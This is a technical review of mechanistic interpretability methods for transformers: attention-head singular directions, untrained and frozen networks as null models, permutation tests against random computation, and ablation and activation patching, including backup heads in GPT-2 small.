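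Ahmad and colleagues describe the flips as perfectly accurate, but they reached that accuracy only by amplifying the directions. At twice the normal strength, 100% of the "he" predictions and 67% of the "she" predictions flipped, and at five times, 100% of the "she" predictions did. Amplifying a direction that favors "she" will eventually produce "she" in any model, so the unamplified results are better evidence. They show that these directions account for most of the choice on "he" prompts and a smaller part on "she" prompts. The change also bypasses any later layer that normally reads these directions, because it goes straight into the final residual stream.

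The method can split a head into several functions. In one layer 9 head known for copying names, the top QK direction responds strongly to the first token of any text, which looks like an attention sink. The seventh direction gives names positive scores (3.5 on average) and verbs negative ones (−4.4), and the twenty-eighth picks out names, especially at their first mention. The masks for these three directions are 0.53, 0.64 and 0.97, so the direction with the smallest singular value has the highest mask. These descriptions come from reading scores on examples, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established the causal role of each direction. If neighbouring singular values are nearly equal, the way functions are divided between their directions is also partly arbitrary.

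### Tracing attention on a single prompt

A mask trained on a thousand prompts gives one answer for all of them. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, use the same QK directions to explain why a head attends where it does on one particular prompt. Suppose that a head attends from position $t$ to position $i$. Its score is

$$x_t^T W_Q^T W_K\, x_i = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot x_t)(v_k \cdot x_i)$$

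Because $x_t$ is a sum of earlier components' outputs, each pair of one earlier component and one singular direction makes its own contribution to the score, and these contributions add up to the whole score exactly. Franco and colleagues call such a pair a signal. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each signal raises the attention weight on position $i$, taking into account that softmax makes all positions compete.
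2. Remove the signals one by one, starting with the most important, until the weight falls below a threshold. In their main experiment the threshold is 2.5 divided by the number of available positions, or 0.17 for 15 positions.
3. Do the same on the side of the attended position.
4. Repeat the procedure for the attention heads that supplied the removed signals, and so on back through the model.

In GPT-2, the resulting circuit for the task with two names has 85 parts and 154 connections on average, and most signals use a single singular direction. An earlier version of the method, which handled softmax less accurately, gave 205 parts and 639 connections.

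The most interesting result is that the circuits Franco and colleagues traced in GPT-2 fall cleanly into two groups, depending on whether the right answer is the first or second name in the sentence. In "Ann and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", the right answer is Ann, the first name, but it would be Tom if Ann gave the book. The same name-copying head in layer 9 appears in both groups, but the signals that direct its attention from the final "to" are very different between the groups, with a negative cosine similarity.

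When the answer is the second name, four earlier heads mark that name as the second item of a pair, and another head writes a matching signal at "to". When the answer is the first name, this mark doesn't help, and the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A researcher who deleted whole heads would find the same head important in both cases and could miss this difference. The result doesn't generalize to a 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, where the circuits group by the wording of the prompt instead.

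The method selects signals by removing them until a head's attention drops, so the selected signals are guaranteed to affect that attention but not necessarily the model's answer. To test their effect on the answer, Franco and colleagues removed signals from the residual stream and ran the rest of the model. This changed performance on the task more than removing random signals did. The residual stream vectors before and after removal had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, which corresponds to a modest but not negligible change of about 14% of the vector's length.

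This supports the claim that the signals matter for the answer, but the evidence for what they mean is weaker. A language model wrote descriptions such as "second item in a parallel pair" after reading the texts on which a signal was strongest. In a larger automated test with different language models, a judge matched the description to such texts significantly more often than to random ones for 63% of GPT-2's signals. Adding the "second item" signal to the first name would test that description directly, because the head should then shift its attention to that name if the description is right.

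## Untrained networks as a control

Deleting a direction can show that a trained model's performance depends on it, but does not show how much of the structure in a plot comes from training. A random matrix serves as a null model for a single table of weights, and a random network can serve as one for a whole analysis. The researcher gives random weights to a network with the same architecture, repeats every step and checks whether the findings disappear.

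In the addition model, both plots pass this check if every weight is random. The embedding's singular values then follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, and each head's scores are 113 unrelated numbers, so the heatmap is an irregular plaid. The result is less clear when researchers randomise only part of the network.

### Training nothing but the embeddings

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the attention heads and MLPs of two-layer transformers at their random starting values. They trained only the token embeddings, the position vectors and the unembedding matrix. The models that added modulo 199 had 203,776 trainable weights, or 0.8% of the network.

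The other tasks were finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in the input, adding two ten-digit numbers, and deciding whether a string of up to 60 brackets is balanced. The table shows the median accuracy over ten runs.

| Task | Frozen interior, width 1,024 | Frozen interior, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 97.2% |
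| Finding a marked value | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Balanced brackets | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100% |

The bracket result means little, because a model whose attention adds up all the preceding positions also reached 97%. That model reached only 18% on marked values and 26% on ten-digit addition, so those two tasks are harder tests. Generalising was easier for the modular-addition models because they trained on 95% of all pairs, whereas the model that adds modulo 113 trained on 30%.

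Random layers can't add by themselves. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the unembedding matrix, the model got 47.9% of its training pairs right but 0.4% of unseen pairs, about the same as guessing. When they trained only the embeddings, the model got 68.3% and 1.2%. It generalised only when they trained both.

The trained embeddings contained circles, like those of fully trained models. Zhong and Andreas describe the algorithm as Clock-like, but only one of their two measurements supports this. Distance irrelevance was 0.88, close to the 0.85 of the standard model in the Clock and Pizza study. Gradient symmetry was also 0.88, much closer to the Pizza model's 0.99 than to the standard model's 0.33.

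### How frozen layers can do useful work

The models that found marked values developed attention patterns like those of induction heads, even though their query and key matrices were untrained. This is possible because training still changes the vectors from which a frozen head computes its attention scores.

The query and key weights in these models have a standard deviation of 0.02, and LayerNorm gives each 1,024-entry vector a length of about 32. Two vectors in random directions then get an attention score of around 0.4 in magnitude, which leaves attention nearly uniform. But the embedding can place vectors along directions that the head's random matrices happen to pair with each other. The score can then exceed 10, which gives the key's position over 20,000 times the weight of a position with a score of zero.

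Random neurons can be useful for a similar reason. In the Pizza algorithm, many neurons that each respond most strongly to a different direction can together double an angle. If the embedding puts the numbers on a circle, 4,096 neurons with random input weights will respond to directions all around it. The unembedding then has to combine their outputs in a suitable way. This would explain why width matters so much, since a model of width 16 has only 64 neurons per layer. However, Zhong and Andreas didn't trace the computation to check.

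In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) separated the contributions of attention and the MLPs. They froze only the query and key matrices in one version of a transformer. In another, they replaced the attention pattern with a fixed random matrix that ignores the input. Both versions had trainable MLPs.

| Task | Fully trained | Frozen queries and keys | Fixed random attention |
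|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a marked value | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Addition modulo 599 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

To find a marked value, a model needs attention that responds to the input, but its query and key matrices don't need to be trained. Modular addition requires neither input-dependent attention nor training those matrices. *Context Staircase* (2026) likewise reports that the attention weights on the two numbers stayed uniform in an attention-only model on addition tasks, while the answers in the training data shaped the embeddings.

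### Low-dimensional subspaces

Zhong and Andreas attribute the success of frozen interiors to what they call subspace selection, in which training steers the model's vectors into a few directions where the random layers already do something useful. To test this, they measured how much of the vectors' variance the top ten principal components explain.

| Task | Embedding, fully trained | Embedding, frozen interior | After layer 2, fully trained | After layer 2, frozen interior |
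|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 42.0% | 72.9% | 13.8% | 44.7% |
| Finding a marked value | 35.5% | 31.3% | 47.7% | 21.5% |
| Ten-digit addition | 45.3% | 55.1% | 87.3% | 63.5% |
| Balanced brackets | 72.0% | 74.9% | 98.2% | 80.9% |

In a 199 by 1,024 matrix of random noise, the top ten directions would explain about 10% of the variance, so both kinds of addition model have clearly structured embeddings. The ten most variable single entries of these embeddings explain less than 4%, so the structure involves combinations of neurons. Zhong and Andreas conclude that both kinds of model work in low-dimensional subspaces. This holds for most of the results in their table, but the last layer of a fully trained addition model is not very concentrated, with the top ten directions explaining 13.8%.

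Dong and colleagues propose rank collapse as the explanation, in which random layers make the vectors of different tokens increasingly similar. This fits their results for deep models well. With a frozen interior, accuracy on ten-digit addition fell from 100% with two layers to 23.5% with eight. Rank collapse explains the modular-addition models less convincingly, because their vectors are most concentrated in the embedding, before any random layer has acted on them.

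Models with frozen interiors also fail on tasks that need many dimensions or a lot of storage. When Zhong and Andreas tested how well models of width 128 could memorise random associations, the fully trained model stored 80.5% of them and the frozen one 4.5%. Frozen models could imitate small random transformers, but their error rose sharply as the width of the imitated model grew from 12 to 32.

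### What this says about an embedding plot

A structured, low-rank embedding can therefore arise without any learned attention or MLP weights, so clean circles in an embedding do not prove that the heads and neurons have learned to add.

Training produced the circles and fitted them to one particular set of random matrices, so the same embedding would probably fail with different random layers. The circuit still runs through the random layers, which supply the non-linear steps that addition needs. The result does not count against the analysis of the model that adds modulo 113, because Nanda and colleagues tested what that model's heads and neurons do.

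### Interpretability scores for random transformers

A test on a random network has also exposed a problem with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds a model's internal vectors from a large set of learned directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept. They often have a language model describe each direction, then score the description by how well it predicts where the direction is active.

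Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights, some of which kept the trained embeddings. In the largest model, the automated interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores were near chance only in a control that gave a token a new random vector every time it appeared.

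That control suggests that the scores measure how easy a direction is to describe, which doesn't require the network to have computed anything interesting. A random network still represents each word consistently, so an autoencoder can find a direction that is active only on "trainers". Heap and colleagues found a difference when they measured how widely each direction's activity spreads over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, while in random models most directions stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

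They conclude only that a high average score is not evidence of learned computation, not that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. The scores separated trained from random versions somewhat better in the smaller models, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers found a clear difference between the two. The problem may therefore be less severe in models as small as the addition model.

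*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. Autoencoders with parts fixed at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. In one version, though, each direction only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, so a learned component could be up to 0.6 times the direction's length.

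### A test against random computation

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content. The researchers had tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has the same problem, because many of its methods return plausible explanations for random networks. It proposes a test with three ingredients:

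- The null hypothesis is that the explanation could have come from random computation.
- The randomisation scheme produces networks that keep the architecture but lack the mechanism in question. The researcher might redraw all the weights, redraw one block of layers, or shuffle the labels.
- The test statistic $T$ measures how well the explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy or how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.

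The researcher applies the same method to the real network and to $B$ random ones, and computes

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T_{\text{null}} \ge T_{\text{obs}}}{B+1}$$

The added 1 keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level for any $B$. With 20 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099.

The paper tries this on linear probes that predict from BERT's internal vectors whether a film review is positive. Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none differed significantly from 100 random versions of BERT. The words of a review carry sentiment, and random layers pass much of that information on. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since the test used only 1,000 sentences and the trained model's advantage grew in later layers.

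In a second experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from Pythia's vectors for their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. Adding random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the final trained layers did significantly better than the random ones. The comparison separates what the layers add from what the embeddings already contain.

### Testing a periodic heatmap

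The same procedure works for the four heads that add modulo 113. The logarithm of the ratio between the weights on $a$ and $b$ is $s(a) - r(b)$, so averaging it over all $b$ recovers the head's score for each number, up to a constant. Let $I_k$ be the squared strength of frequency $k$ in these 113 scores. A suitable test statistic is Fisher's $g$, which *Robust detection of periodic time series measured from biological systems* uses to find rhythms in gene activity:

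$$g = \frac{\max_k I_k}{\sum_k I_k}$$

The share of the variance that the strongest wave explains, $g$, was between 92.4% and 99.1% in the four heads. Because $g$ is already the maximum over all 56 frequencies, it needs no further correction for searching through them.

The number of heads does need a correction, just as the number of bases does in a search for a sparse spectrum. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on brain imaging, explains the usual remedy. At least one false positive occurs exactly when the largest statistic passes the cutoff, so the cutoff should come from the distribution of the largest. The steps are:

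1. Choose the randomisation scheme and the statistic before looking at the results.
2. Build 100 random networks from different seeds and compute $g$ for every head in each.
3. Keep only the largest $g$ from each network.
4. Compare each real head with these 100 maxima, using the formula for $\hat p$.

For pure noise there is also an exact formula, which *Comprehensive analysis of circadian periodic pattern in plant transcriptome* gives with a misprinted sign. The corrected version is

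$$P(g > x) = \sum_{j=1}^{\lfloor 1/x \rfloor} (-1)^{j-1} \binom{n}{j} (1 - jx)^{n-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of frequencies, 56 here.

Redrawing every weight at random gives too weak a control. A head's score is a linear function of the embedding, so if the embedding consists of waves, even a random head has periodic scores. A stricter control keeps the trained embedding and redraws only the heads' weights. If the embedding has six equal, perpendicular circles, a random head mixes all six in random proportions, and the formula applies with $n = 6$.

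| Null model | 5% cutoff for one head | 5% cutoff for the best of four heads |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | 12% | 14% |
| Trained embedding, random heads | 62% | 71% |

All four heads pass both tests comfortably. The finding that needs explaining is therefore that each head uses almost a single frequency, not that the heatmaps are periodic. A real embedding's circles are unequal, and a dominant circle would raise the stricter cutoffs, so researchers should simulate random heads with the actual embedding.

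### Testing an embedding spectrum

One possible statistic for the spectrum is the share of the embedding's total squared length in the top few singular directions. The trained embedding in *Grokking on modular addition* has 92% in its top eight directions, while a freshly initialised random table of the same size, 113 by 128, has about 22%.

The result changes if the null model is a network with trained embeddings whose interior weights are frozen at random values. In the models of Zhong and Andreas, the top ten components explained 72.9% of the embedding's variance when the interior was frozen and 42.0% when the whole network was trained. A typical fully trained model would therefore get a p-value close to 1. Its spectrum is evidence that training shaped the embedding, but not that the heads and neurons learned anything.

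Random rotations of the residual stream can't serve as a null model for a spectrum, because rotation leaves singular values unchanged and every p-value would be exactly 1. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends these rotations as one of several controls that take little compute.

Comparing a trained model with a hundred random networks can show that the model is unusual, but not that another training run would produce the same heads. Testing that requires retraining the model. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) trained up to 50 copies of small language models and matched each head with the most similar one in the same layer of another copy. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated patterns have some similarity,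 and 0.70 is hard to judge without the same figure for untrained copies.

### A low bar

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls correcting these artefacts "a low bar". We already know that a trained network's weights aren't random, so rejecting the hypothesis that they are shows only that training affected the statistic. It isn't evidence for one algorithm over another, and several may fit the same network equally well.

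The addition model shows how easy even the stricter heatmap test is to pass. The patterns of heads 1 and 3 cancel, yet both heads pass the test, along with heads 0 and 2.

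## Ablation and patching: connecting a pattern to a circuit

Comparing a model with random networks can show that training produced a pattern, but not that the model's answers depend on it. To test that, a researcher has to change something inside the model while it runs and see what happens to the answer.

### Three ways to change an activation

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over many inputs, so the output no longer varies with the input but any constant contribution remains. Activation patching replaces it with the same component's output on another, carefully chosen input.

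In the addition model, ablating with zeros instead of means can change the result. Zeroing the connection that carries the equals sign's own vector past the attention heads raises the loss to 19.1. But that vector is the same on every input, so its mean is the vector itself, and mean ablation would leave the loss at $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$. The choice hardly matters for the connection that bypasses the MLP, where Nanda and colleagues tried both methods. The loss rose to $9.1 \times 10^{-7}$ with zeros and $7.3 \times 10^{-7}$ with means, and accuracy didn't change.

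Patching needs two inputs. Take "100 50 =", where the answer is 37, as the clean input and "20 50 =", where it is 70, as the corrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions:

- Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. If the model stops answering 37, it needed the clean activation.
- Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. If the model now answers 37, the clean activation was sufficient to restore the answer.

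Both inputs have 50 in second place, so neither test can detect a component that responds only to the second number. The two directions can also disagree. Suppose that components A and B both feed a third component, C:

| What C needs | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | Breaks the answer | Changes nothing |
| Either A or B | Changes nothing | Restores the answer |

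A component that looks unnecessary under noising may therefore just have a backup. Denoising can also mislead, because a late component already contains the results of everything before it. For example, denoising the addition model's final residual stream would restore the right answer every time without showing how the model adds.

### Ablations in the addition model

Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the model and also replaced parts with the formulas that their account predicts.

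| Change | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.41 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace 433 neurons with formulas in waves of one frequency each | $2.48 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the waves in $a+b$ at the key frequencies in the neurons | $5.54 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | $7.24 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Keep only ten directions of the neuron activations | $1.19 \times 10^{-7}$ |
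| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raises the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency does no harm. Removing all the others together lowers the loss by 70%, but the loss was already tiny, so the improvement is small. Increasing the right answer's lead over every other answer by about 1.2 logits would produce the same drop.

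The ten directions are the cosine and sine directions that the neuron-to-logit matrix reads. Removing the other 502 directions of the neuron activations halves the loss, so these ten are sufficient. Removing the ten instead gives a loss of 5.27, which is worse than the 4.7 of a model that assigns equal probability to every answer, because what remains in the neurons makes the model confident in wrong answers. The improvement from removing the other 502 shows that this damage doesn't come from deleting directions as such.

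These results come from interventions at different points in the model. Removing a frequency from the logits edits the output after the model has computed it. This would hurt the performance of both a model using Pizza and a model using Clock, since both output waves in $a+b-c$. Replacing the neurons with formulas intervenes one step earlier. It confirms what the neurons output, but not how the heads and the ReLU produce it.

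### Restricted loss, excluded loss and the phases of training

Nanda and colleagues used the same ablations to define two measures, which they tracked through training. Restricted loss is the model's loss when its logits keep only a constant and the waves in $a+b$ at the five key frequencies. It falls when the model can already add using those waves, even if other components of the logits still make its answers wrong. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with the key frequencies removed from the logits. Removing them should barely change the loss of a model that has memorised its training pairs, because memorised answers are spread over many frequencies.

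| | Memorisation (passes 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | High | Still high | Drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Sparsity of the embedding's Fourier spectrum | Roughly flat | No sharp rise | Rises sharply |

During circuit formation, the training and test losses hardly move, but the excluded loss rises, which shows that the model's answers on its training pairs increasingly depend on the key frequencies. In the cleanup phase, weight decay removes the memorised solution, which has larger weights than the circuit. Accuracy on unseen pairs rises sharply only then.

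The embedding plot is therefore a late indicator. Nanda and colleagues measured sparsity with the Gini coefficient, which stays low while memorised material still fills the rest of the spectrum, even if the model is already using the key frequencies. Someone who checked it after 9,000 passes could conclude that the model had only memorised. Individual waves can appear much earlier, but a clean circle doesn't show that the model uses the wave, while excluded loss does.

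Both measures require the researcher to know the key frequencies, which come from the finished model. Nanda and colleagues suggest avoiding this requirement by computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies separately and taking the largest. This method still assumes that the circuit will consist of waves. They also have no way to predict when the sudden drop in test loss will come.

### Head ablation in GPT-2 small

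Ablations are easy to get wrong. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code meant to zero one of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads at a time and found that it didn't remove individual heads.

GPT-2 concatenates its heads' outputs into one vector, where each head has its own block of entries, and then multiplies that vector by the output matrix. After that multiplication, every entry can contain something from every head. The code zeroed a block after the multiplication, so it removed a slice of all the heads' combined output instead of one head's output. The same mistake is easy to make with the addition model because the wrong version would run without an error. Its four heads of size 32 fill exactly 128 entries, which is also the width of the residual stream.

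Huang compared the two versions on a copying task, in which the model reads four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. The effects of the 144 ablations were almost uncorrelated between the versions (0.057), and no head was among the five most important in both.

Accuracy can miss the effect of an ablation. GPT-2 small gets 99.5% of the copying examples right, but its average log-probability for the correct word is −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%. An ablation can lower that probability a lot before any answer changes. On a set of small additions, the model gets nothing right to begin with, so accuracy can't fall. Huang therefore measured log-probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one, also because it changes gradually, but they warn that damaging a model indiscriminately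 can improve this difference if the model was confident in the wrong answer.

With the corrected code, Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on half of the examples and tested them on the other half:

| Heads | Average loss of log-probability per head |
|---|---|
| The five selected heads | 0.412 |
| Five random heads | 0.029 |
| Five other heads from the same layers | 0.051 |

None of 1,000 random draws matched the effect of the selected heads, so the effect is clearly real, but it's less clear that it has anything to do with copying. Ablating the selected heads also hurt the additions, and the extra damage to copying was not convincingly larger than for random heads ($p = 0.078$). The evidence was weaker still in a rerun with 500 examples ($p = 0.274$). On a smaller relative of GPT-2, the selected heads passed this test.

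Three of the five heads are in the first layer, where no head can be an induction head, which supports Huang's caution. These three probably do something that many tasks need. Ranking heads by ablation effect finds those that a behaviour depends on, which may not be the ones that carry it out. Huang used only zero ablation, so some of the effect may come from later layers receiving a vector they never received in training.

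### Compensation by other heads

Even a correct ablation can show too small an effect if other heads compensate for the missing one. The standard example is the task with two names in GPT-2 small, where three heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the right name's original lead of 2.57 over the wrong one by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

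This is the case where C needs either A or B. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can match an irrelevant head on every measurement of it in the intact model. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once with the name movers in place and once without them, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup then ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When they instead removed three other heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much performance drops. The method requires knowing the main heads first.

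Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation in many models on ordinary text, but it was incomplete and varied widely between prompts. Part of it came from the last LayerNorm, which rescales what remains after the ablation. In GPT-2 small, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation for ablated name movers to two heads that normally make the correct name less likely.

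That last finding suggests that nothing needs to switch on for a model to appear to repair itself after a deletion. Suppose one head adds 2 to the lead of the right name, and a later head always subtracts 30% of whatever the first one added, leaving a total of 1.4. If a researcher deletes the first head, both contributions vanish and the lead falls by 1.4 instead of 2. The second head still works the same way, but the model appears to have repaired 0.6 of the damage.

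Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is the general explanation. They use pairs of prompts with opposite answers and set a component's activation anywhere on the line between its two natural values. The dose $\lambda$ is 1 for the original value, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the value from the other prompt. Over this range, they find that a later component $r$ contributes approximately

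$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

with a fixed slope $\gamma_r$. A negative slope makes it a counterweight. Of 81 later directions in four language models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. So did seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small, all of them counterweights.

A head that looks dormant can follow the same rule. If $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -0.5$, it contributes 0 in the intact model, so it looks inactive there, but it contributes 0.5 at the midpoint. The two accounts of the backups are therefore easier to reconcile than they seem, although three of the ten heads didn't clearly fit a line and may work differently.

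The dose also explains why zero and mean ablation can disagree. Suppose a component's activation is 3 on one prompt and 1 on its partner. Zero ablation is then a dose of 3, which overshoots the partner's value. If the average over the dataset is 2.5, mean ablation is a dose of 0.5, a quarter of the way to the partner's value. The same component might therefore seem crucial under one method and unimportant under the other.

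The four heads in the addition model can't adjust to one another, because they all read the same residual stream at the same time. Ablating a single head can still mislead. For example, deleting only head 1 would end its cancellation with head 3, so head 3's attention pattern would affect the neurons, which it doesn't do in the intact model.

Small models with more layers do have spare heads. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, studied a transformer with four layers of eight heads that learns made-up functions from examples in its prompt. They found several heads doing similar jobs and settled for a minimal sufficient set. To see which earlier heads help the main output head find its target, they kept one at a time and replaced the rest with their means. This can reveal a useful head that deleting one head at a time would miss because a spare does the same job.

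### A two-head model that picks a name

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained very small models on a simplified two-name version of the task. The input is a start token, three names and a marker, and the answer is the name that occurs only once, so the answer to "John Mary Mary" is John and the answer to "John Mary John" is Mary. With six names there are 60 possible inputs. A model with one layer and one head gives each name a probability of about 50%. With two heads of size 4 and no MLP, the model is always right.

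At the marker, head 0 divides its attention about equally between the first two names. Head 1 attends to the third name and, according to the heatmaps, to whichever earlier name is the answer. Adhikari concludes that head 1 finds the name that differs from the repeated one.

A single layer can't do that. The query always comes from the marker, so the score of each position depends only on the name there and on the position. In "John Mary Mary" and "John Mary John", the ratio between the weights on the first and second names has to be the same. The heatmaps probably average over inputs that behave differently. Suppose that the head has a fixed ranking of the six names, attends to the higher-ranked name in the input, and prefers the third position when that name occurs twice:

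| Input | If John ranks higher | If Mary ranks higher | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Mary Mary | First name | Third name | Half first, half third |
| John Mary John | Third name | Second name | Half second, half third |

The averages match the pattern that Adhikari describes, yet the head never compares two names. Heatmaps of single inputs would settle the matter.

One of Adhikari's interventions fits this reading. When Adhikari replaced all six name vectors with their average, head 0 behaved as before and head 1 attended mostly to the third position. A ranking would produce this result if all the names ranked equally. Adhikari also trained a new model without position vectors, and it reached about 70% accuracy. This shows that positions help with the task, but not how the original model uses them.

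The spectral analysis is weaker. Adhikari uses the kind of eigenvalue test that Elhage and colleagues applied to induction heads. Head 0's OV eigenvalues are all positive, which fits copying, while head 1's are mixed. But a head of size 4 has only four nonzero eigenvalues, so a lopsided split of signs is much less surprising than it would be in a large model. Adhikari reads the QK eigenvalues as suppression, but they have little bearing on the answer because they describe how vectors attend to similar vectors, and only the marker's query affects the answer here.

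The best evidence comes from the heads' outputs. Head 0's output points mostly along the sum of the two name vectors, and head 1's mostly along the right name minus the wrong one. Adding the two outputs cancels the wrong name. Patching could test this directly. Copying head 1's output from "John Mary Mary" into "John Mary John" should change the answer from Mary to John, and copying head 0's output should change little.

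Adhikari intervened on the connections between layers in a model with two layers of one head each. Subtracting the first layer's output from what the second head uses for its queries, values or keys reduced accuracy by about 100%, 93% and 27%, respectively. The second head clearly relies on the first, though subtraction is a form of zero ablation and also removes any constant part of the first layer's output.

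### Tests with a known answer

In February 2023, Stephen Casper published a one-layer transformer that reads two numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs 0 or 1 according to a secret rule. The challenge was to recover the rule from the network. Casper had trained the network on half of the possible pairs, and it labels 98.6% of all pairs correctly.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges*, saw no obvious pattern in the model's eight attention heads. When they fixed every head's attention weights at their averages, the model gave the same answer on 92.9% of pairs. With fixed attention, the residual stream after the heads is a sum of one vector for each number, so they could infer the model's behaviour largely from its embeddings. Two directions in that stream mattered most. The model outputs 1 when the values along both are past a threshold, and the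 MLP does little more than combine these values.

They tested this by resampling. If only the two thresholds matter, swapping in values from other inputs should not hurt accuracy as long as each new value is on the same side of its threshold as the one it replaces. When they made all the swaps their account allows, the model kept about 94% accuracy.

They couldn't recover the rule, and they argued that the model had never learned it but had stored the shapes of the labelled regions in a compressed form. Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, then revealed a rule made of two curves, a straight line and a term that repeats with period 8. Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk" and took it as a warning that networks may often interpolate between examples instead of running a neat program like the one for modular addition.

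*Thoughts about the mechanistic interpretability challenge*, by another researcher, reaches a different conclusion about the same network, reporting that attention does matter, but mainly in two heads. Leaving those two unchanged and holding the other six fixed raises the agreement from 92.9% to 98.9%, so the two heads account for most of the answers that had changed. In this account, the model treats each value of the first number as a row and assigns one label or the other to parts of that row. Four of the 1,024 neurons reproduce 98.7% of the model's answers when everything else after the attention layer is removed.

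The author chose those four neurons deliberately and already knew the secret rule, which made it easier to see the rule's curves in their activity. Still, the attention result is hard to dismiss. The resampling tests had not revealed it because they tested the steps from the residual stream to the answer, and so gave little evidence about how the heads produced that stream. The second account acknowledges that its author had no sure way to check it either.

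The puzzle had a known answer for the labels but not for the network. *Tracr* (2023) avoids this problem by compiling a short program directly into transformer weights, so the algorithm is known from the start. But *InterpBench* (2024) objects that most of the weights and activations in such a model are zero and that, unlike trained models, it never stores several features in overlapping directions. A method could therefore work well on compiled models and fail on trained ones. *InterpBench* instead trains transformers to follow a prescribed circuit while keeping their weights and activations similar to those of ordinary models, so that researchers can check whether a method finds that circuit.
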